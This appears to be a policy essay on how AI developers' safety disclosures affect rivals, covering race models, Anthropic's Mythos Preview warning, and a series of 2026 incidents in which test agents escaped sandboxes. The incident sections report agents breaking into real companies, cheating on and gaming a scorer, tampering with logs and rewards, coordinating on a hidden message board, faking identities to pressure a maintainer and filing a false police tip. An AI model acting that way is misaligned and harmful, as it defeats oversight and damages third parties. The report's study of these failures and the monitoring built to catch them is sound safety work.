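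Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever its competitor is close behind. When they are private, only a team with low capability does, and it wins only if its competitor is weak too.

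Public information can also make the race safer. If each team values the other's success half as much as its own and the maximum capability is 0.5, the formulas give a 78% risk with private information and 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information reduced risk only where hostility was low and capability mattered little compared with willingness to take risks.

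*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions to win when they learn they are close. Public information is riskier than private information only if small leads usually decide the race. For the values plotted in the paper, where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, public information becomes riskier once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning.

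They illustrate both kinds of race with Cold War cases. They chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases do not test it. Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the delayed Vanguard project a priority, and the United States launched a satellite four months later.

An exaggerated lead can evidently also push rivals to try to catch up. In the missile race, Khrushchev tried to discourage the Americans by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own missile production. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

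Some economic models support Khrushchev's reasoning. Ding cites work from 2026 by Kocourek and Kováč, and by Shao, Wu and Zhang, in which a company that reveals its progress can persuade a rival to give up. Ding's own result holds only if the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would be more eager to publish. Hostility between competitors also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

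Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like a race that rivals can still win. Leads last months, and developers that are behind keep releasing new models, so a warning is unlikely to make any of them give up. It is less clear how much a small lead matters. It may not matter much if several companies can sell similar products, but it would matter a great deal if the first company to automate its own research could then outpace everyone else.

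Experiments offer only limited evidence on how rivals respond to learning that they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

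The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after an opponent had made one. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment did not vary what players knew about each other, so it can't show whether disclosure makes people take more risks.

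### The Mythos Preview warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

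Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free usage. It described some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had found, without helping attackers. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

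The company gave defensive reasons for going public. It expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, perhaps including some less committed to using it safely, and it wanted maintainers to fix their software first. It promised to report what it learned within 90 days and invited other AI companies to help set standards. It held back general release because it still needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was a primary motive for the limited release.

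Competitors could learn of Anthropic's progress directly, whereas the rival in Ding's model has to infer it from the danger. Anthropic said in the announcement that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet on a range of coding tasks, and in the model's system card it reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model. Google, which builds competing models, was a partner and could use Mythos Preview itself. According to SecurityWeek, Fortune had also published a story about Mythos less than two weeks before the announcement. If a competitor sped up that spring, it could have been reacting to the warning, the scores or the earlier story.

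### What OpenAI did next

On 5 February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave vetted security workers more freedom to use its models. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced hacking abilities for a small set of partners. Claw Times says Axios first ran a headline about a staggered release of a new model and then corrected it.

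On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security work. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, interpreted this as OpenAI's response to Mythos, but noted that the programme dated from February. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 itself on 5 March, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) introduced the first organisations in the programme and argued that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

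The expansion may well have been a peer response, but it is weak evidence of pursuit. OpenAI adapted a model it had already released and offered it to defenders, which it could do without bringing forward a training run. If OpenAI was finalising the product by 9 April, it had probably begun the work before Anthropic's announcement, though possibly after Fortune's story. Ding concludes that we cannot tell from public records whether the Mythos disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

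Governments can also change release schedules. In June OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told employees that the federal government had asked for this. SiliconANGLE (2026) compared the arrangement to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. From the release alone, it would have been hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI was following Anthropic's example or a government request.

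There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. Ding cites the company's own account of how it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. No safety warning was involved, but the episode shows how quickly a frontier developer can redirect its research when it thinks others are ahead.

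### Warnings as advertising

Altman responded to the Mythos announcement on 21 April by accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that he compared the company to someone who had built a bomb and now said "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

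The $100 million was the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away, but the company was also selling access. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens.

Independent tests support much of the warning. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, in a field that was already advancing fast.

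It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

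Epoch AI concluded that the AI model's abilities were not just hype. But an accurate warning can still attract customers, and in Ding's model that kind of publicity counts as an outside reward. Anthropic's willingness to publish therefore does not show that the warning lowered the risk of an accident.

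## How one incident report led other developers to check their own records

Competitors can learn from an incident report how a test went wrong, and those that run similar tests can check their own records for the same fault. Anthropic checked its records in July 2026, two days after OpenAI reported that its models had broken into another company's systems. By late September, Meta and Google had also confirmed incidents. But one testing contractor, Irregular, had worked with all four developers, so some of them may have been reacting to news from Irregular rather than to a rival's report.

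### OpenAI's report and Anthropic's search

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had got into its systems. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

The agents had been taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in a shared server that supplied software packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on public products to measure the models' full ability.

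OpenAI explained the agents' persistence a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

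On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It also stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was online. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15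 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

This search is the summer's clearest example of one developer responding to another's disclosure. Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search, acted within two days, and interrupted its own testing. Another explanation is hard to find, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest incidents, in April, had gone undetected for about three months.

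Hugging Face published its report five days before OpenAI did, but that report apparently did not lead other developers to check their own records. Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had attacked someone, while OpenAI revealed that the attack had started in a developer's own safety test.

### The contractor that four developers shared

All four developers had breaches to find because of Irregular's mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had confirmed the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue. Constantin therefore treats the episode largely as a failure to manage a supplier, and less as evidence that four developers had each lost control of a model.

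The shared fault made the incidents alike, but it doesn't explain why the companies learned of them in July. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a capture-the-flag exercise. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

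The order of events suggests that Anthropic's warning led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. If so, OpenAI's report of 21 July helped uncover a second OpenAI incident eight days later. But Irregular was also investigating independently and might have found the other cases anyway.

A shared contractor can privately warn several developers at once, but only about faults it knows of. Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's internal tests, so Anthropic had to learn about that attack from OpenAI.

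The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, independently discovered another incident after its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

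AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Irregular's mistake doesn't explain this incident. AISI discovered it through ordinary network monitoring, not through OpenAI's disclosure, and then began to audit its past tests for similar behaviour.

AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August. The next day, OpenAI (2026) published an account of what AISI and Irregular had found. According to CyberScoop, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers the same day to preview a framework for evaluating models before release. The meeting and the timing of AISI's own report could each have influenced when OpenAI published.

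### Meta and Google

On 5 August The Information published Mann's article *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, in which unnamed sources said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident later that day, Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters. Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

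On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents from May that the Wall Street Journal had already reported. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used credentials it found in a public repository to enter two others. Sabin writes that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information.

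If Irregular's dates are right, Meta had known for about a week before it said anything publicly, and Google for about seven weeks. Both companies were confirming what journalists had already reported, so their statements are not good evidence that a rival's disclosure made them publish. Meta may have been preparing its own account. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it promised a "full retrospective". The earlier disclosures may have helped the journalists, who could ask about Irregular's other clients once Anthropic had named the company.

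The table shows how each developer learned of its incident and who first made its part public.

| Incident | How the developer learned of it | First public account of its part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | Own security alert on 19 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests | Own search on 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | From Irregular on 29 July | OpenAI, 4 August |
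| OpenAI model in AISI's tests | From AISI on 3 August | OpenAI and AISI, 4 August |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | The Information, 5 August |
| Google model in Irregular's tests | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | The Wall Street Journal, by 18 September |

Constantin's list of four companies doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Irregular's statement concerned faults in its own tests, so it gives no information about developers that test their models elsewhere. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell whether a company missing from the list had no incident, didn't search, or found something and kept it private.

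### How much they published

OpenAI's first report was short, and on 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for details of how the attack had happened. The next day Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency", including the release of details that others could study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI added more information on 28 and 29 July and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August.

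In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. In a longer and much less flattering account in August, it disclosed that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They rebuilt the affected server, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had made a new board. A competitor could learn from the July report to check whether its sandboxes were sealed, but it would need the August account to prompt it to ask whether its own staff had seen warnings and failed to pass them on.

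OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited the investigators back twice to examine more data.

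Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

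The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, so readers do not have to rely on the company's word for that. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, but the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July and can't establish how well the company handled the warnings it received in May.

Anthropic described each of its incidents separately and quoted some of the models' reasoning. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and held back the others to protect the organisations that Claude had entered. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts, and was still planning it as of 31 August.

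Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing but listed reasons why its own incidents were different. It had found them through its own search, its models had not needed an unknown flaw to get online, and its newest model had stopped by itself. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a developer fails to make a model behave as intended. The comparison may be fair, but it shows how a company that publishes after a rival can make its own failure look less serious.

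A month later, Anthropic gave alignment more weight. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems besides the operational ones. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Meta and Google published far less. In its first statement, Meta said little more than that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular's mistake. Google relied on a statement by Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, who said the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). A competitor that already knew about Irregular's mistake would have learned little from either statement.

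### What they changed

Anthropic's changes are further evidence that a rival's report can influence safety work. The company had relied largely on the test environment, or sandbox, to contain its models. It built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave the sandbox, blocks them and alerts a person. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had also made clear that it should strengthen the sandbox itself, although no Claude model had broken out of one in the July incidents.

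Anthropic's researchers also used OpenAI's report in an experiment. They deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it tampered with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that rewarding cheating in training can lead to this kind of behavior, but it does not show that this caused OpenAI's incident. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details.

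Some of the new rules may reach competitors through the companies that test their models. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to block internet access by default, have the model try to escape before the real test begins, and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asked them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than only that it has no access.

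If a contractor adopts such rules for all its work, its other clients benefit too. Irregular went further and temporarily cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular also began a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would take part.

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. It had already been using similar monitors elsewhere, but not on the tests that led to the attack. In a later check, OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding could help competitors decide whether the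 monitoring is worth the expense.

### The training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune (2026) noted that the framework already committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.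 Since both reasons came from inside the company, the pause was probably not a response to Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's position appeared to change within two weeks. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, by which time most of the training had resumed.

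Anthropic probably decided to pause independently of OpenAI. OpenAI announced its pause only 13 days before Anthropic's post, by which time Anthropic's own pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over, so it must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also had an obvious reason of its own to stop, since it had just found three incidents. OpenAI's announcement may have made Anthropic more willing to tell the public.

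Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, signed by leaders of both companies, that asked for a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic described its own pause as a response to the incidents.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from October, describes several discoveries from searches that continued after the pauses. OpenAI found that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day it announced another pause in training. Sam Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how the company's agents had used the internet during training and testing. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

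An incident as minor as the false tip would probably have gone unreported a year earlier. Outsiders had also started looking for incidents. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found signs of attempted attacks on American and Canadian government websites. It thought the American attempt appeared to come from OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the Canadian ones. Such searches gave developers a reason unrelated to their competitors to report incidents.

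### What disclosure cost

Two days after Meta's brief public confirmation, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She thanked the company for sharing its preliminary findings, then asked for far more information than Anthropic had volunteered, including a time-stamped account of the incident, the full instructions the model had received, and complete transcripts. She also asked about any earlier unauthorised access and why Meta had not disclosed it. She gave Meta a month to answer.

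The letter also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't mention Google. According to Irregular, Google already knew about its incidents. Google stayed out of the letter because it hadn't disclosed them, though it could not have been sure that journalists would take until September to find out.

Other lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. California sued OpenAI in November.

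Some of these problems came from the incidents and not from disclosure. Hugging Face had already reported the attack and was investigating it, so staying silent would probably have delayed OpenAI's political and legal trouble, not prevented it. By contrast, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's Claude had entered had not noticed, and Anthropic might have escaped public criticism altogether if it had not searched. Anthropic's experience is therefore more discouraging for a competitor deciding whether to check its own records.

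Developers also risked losing customers. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. Aviation regulators have tried to make reporting less risky by protecting people who report their mistakes.

### Whether the reports were advertising

Some observers thought the reports were good for business. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. He argued that the real story was a company's failure to contain its own test, and that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in embarrassing American companies, but OpenAI's July post gives the criticism some support. The post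 described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security workers to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

The criticism applies less well to the other companies. Claude got into real systems through weak passwords and other basic faults, which does not demonstrate rare skill. Meta and Google waited for journalists, which they would have had little reason to do if they had wanted publicity. AISI, which does not sell models, reported deceptive behaviour more serious than anything in Irregular's tests. METR and Redwood Research examined the evidence in the Hugging Face case themselves.

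Others accepted that the incidents had happened but thought people were exaggerating their importance. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that this was not "AI going rogue on its own", because the companies had deliberately turned off the safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued instead that few people seemed ready to accept what the Hugging Face attack implied. Its writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

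OpenAI later found some support for Soltan's point. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. But developers have to turn safeguards off to learn what a model could do without them, so the tests themselves are still dangerous.

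## How publishing test reports became a custom, and how far it is kept

The large American developers now publish a system card with nearly every major model, and most started before any law required it. A few companies set an example and others followed. Once cards were common, a missing one stood out. Journalists, advocates and employees of rival companies could name the developer responsible, and research groups could grade the companies side by side. Developers have only recently begun to volunteer reports of incidents.

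### From model cards to system cards

The idea came from researchers mostly at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach a short document on its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. One example compared a smile detector's error rates by age and sex. The paper addressed unfair errors and unsuitable uses, not weapons or loss of control.

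OpenAI wrote brief model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it published a "system card" of about 60 pages that covered the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. The card gave examples of dangerous answers from early versions. It also described a test by the group that later became METR, in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

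Anthropic, Meta and Google all published model cards with major models later that year. They may have been copying OpenAI, but from July 2023 the White House commitments also included publishing a report with each significant model. OpenAI's card came four months before the commitments and may have influenced what the government asked for.

By 2026 the practice had reached smaller and foreign developers. Free Systems maintains a collection of 28 cards, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, and some from Mistral in France, the American start-up Thinking Machines, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. The collection is of little use for tracing the trend, because only four of the cards date from before California's law took effect in January 2026, and all four are OpenAI's.

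### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

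The card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. It was six pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Policy researchers complained that they could not tell whether Google had kept its promises. At the end of the month, Google published a fuller version with results from its dangerous-capability tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, but Google said it had kept them.

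Google's departure from its stated plan is fairly good evidence that criticism had an effect. It published both versions of the card well before Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available in June. The critics were mainly journalists and advocates, so competitors influenced Google indirectly, by making prompt reports normal enough that a three-week delay was news.

In the same month, OpenAI also made an exception, releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Without rejecting the custom, Google argued that it did not apply yet, and OpenAI argued that it did not apply to GPT-4.1. OpenAI had the better case, because Google called its own new model its most intelligent and the public was already using it.

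### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. A day earlier its chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages, so many people were already asking how the company tested its models.

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* describes how researchers at two of xAI's competitors reacted to the scandal. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor. He said that xAI had released no system card and no results on dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. He said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did publish such reports.

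Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and said it broke with the best practices of other major developers. He conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems too, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so both men appealed to industry practice.

The critics had a commercial interest in embarrassing xAI, as Barak acknowledged. That hardly weakens their main complaint, since anyone could see that there was no card, but it is more of a reason for caution about Marks's claim that xAI had not tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, though the results were still not public.

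Hendrycks's reply may have made it harder for xAI to stay silent. Once an adviser had confirmed that the company ran tests, readers had more reason, as in Dye's model, to suspect that it was withholding bad results.

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a card for Grok 4 and a new version of its safety framework. The card reported tests of the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and of how often it complied with harmful requests or gave dishonest answers. xAI also published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, and Free Systems lists one for Grok 4.6 from August 2026.

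The criticism probably contributed, but xAI had other reasons to act. It had promised a safety framework at Seoul and had published only a draft. The European Union's duties for makers of the most capable models began on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety section of the EU's code. European law can explain why xAI wrote up its tests that summer, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company published them, since the code mainly requires reports to the regulator.

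### What the rankings can show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies on much more than their test reports. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects public documents and sends each company a survey. A panel of experts then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averages the grades. The table shows the overall grades in three editions.

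| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

The grades do not show a general improvement, although California began to require publication by law during this period. Small changes are hard to interpret because the institute added indicators for the 2026 edition on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents, a new expert joined the panel, and the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. xAI's fall could reflect worse conduct, the new indicators, or its failure to return the survey, which it had not missed since the first edition.

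The index's grades for information sharing relate more closely to test reports. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and no other company received higher than a D+. But these grades also depend on other things, including whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

The institute admits that it has trouble telling a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little. A company could therefore raise its grade just by publishing more, which gives it a reason to follow the custom. The index also includes recommendations for each company. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, as one would expect if companies cared about the ranking. But the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal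 deadlines approached.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford began in 2023, is better evidence that a ranking can cause disclosure. It gives companies up to 100 points for what they reveal about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and each company revealed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators. The request clearly prompted much of this disclosure, though the companies might have published some of it eventually.

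The average then fell to about 40 in December 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers had added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. The Stanford team suggested that these companies disclose enough to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to lead. If so, criticism and rankings can bring laggards up to the usual level of disclosure without raising that level.

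The research firm SemiAnalysis checked whether nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 models had a published result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the other 13, the company had disclosed something about safety, but no result for that specific model.

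These figures probably exaggerate the gap with American developers. The count includes every release and goes back to 2021, before OpenAI had published a system card for any of its models. The summary gives no matching count for American companies, which also release minor models without much documentation. A single total for almost six years also cannot show whether Chinese practice is improving. Still, nine models out of 857 is so few that publishing safety results at launch was clearly not a custom among these companies.

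The companies may also have tested models privately, as China Economic Review notes, and some testing in China is only partly public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found serious risks, but most of the published results are anonymous, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer model, and a developer with a poor result risks little public embarrassment.

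Legal duties make the recent trend in the United States hard to interpret. Large developers that published cards in 2024 were following a custom or keeping a promise, but those that publish them in 2026 may be doing so only because the law requires it, or they might have published anyway. The law may also have ended Google's 2025 exception, since labeling a model "experimental" would probably not delay the duty to publish.

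The custom is easier to see where the law requires less. Thinking Machines publishes cards, although its revenue may be too small for California's strictest requirements to apply. Large developers' cards also cover much more than a summary of catastrophic risks, including tests of whether a model flatters its users.

### What the reports leave out

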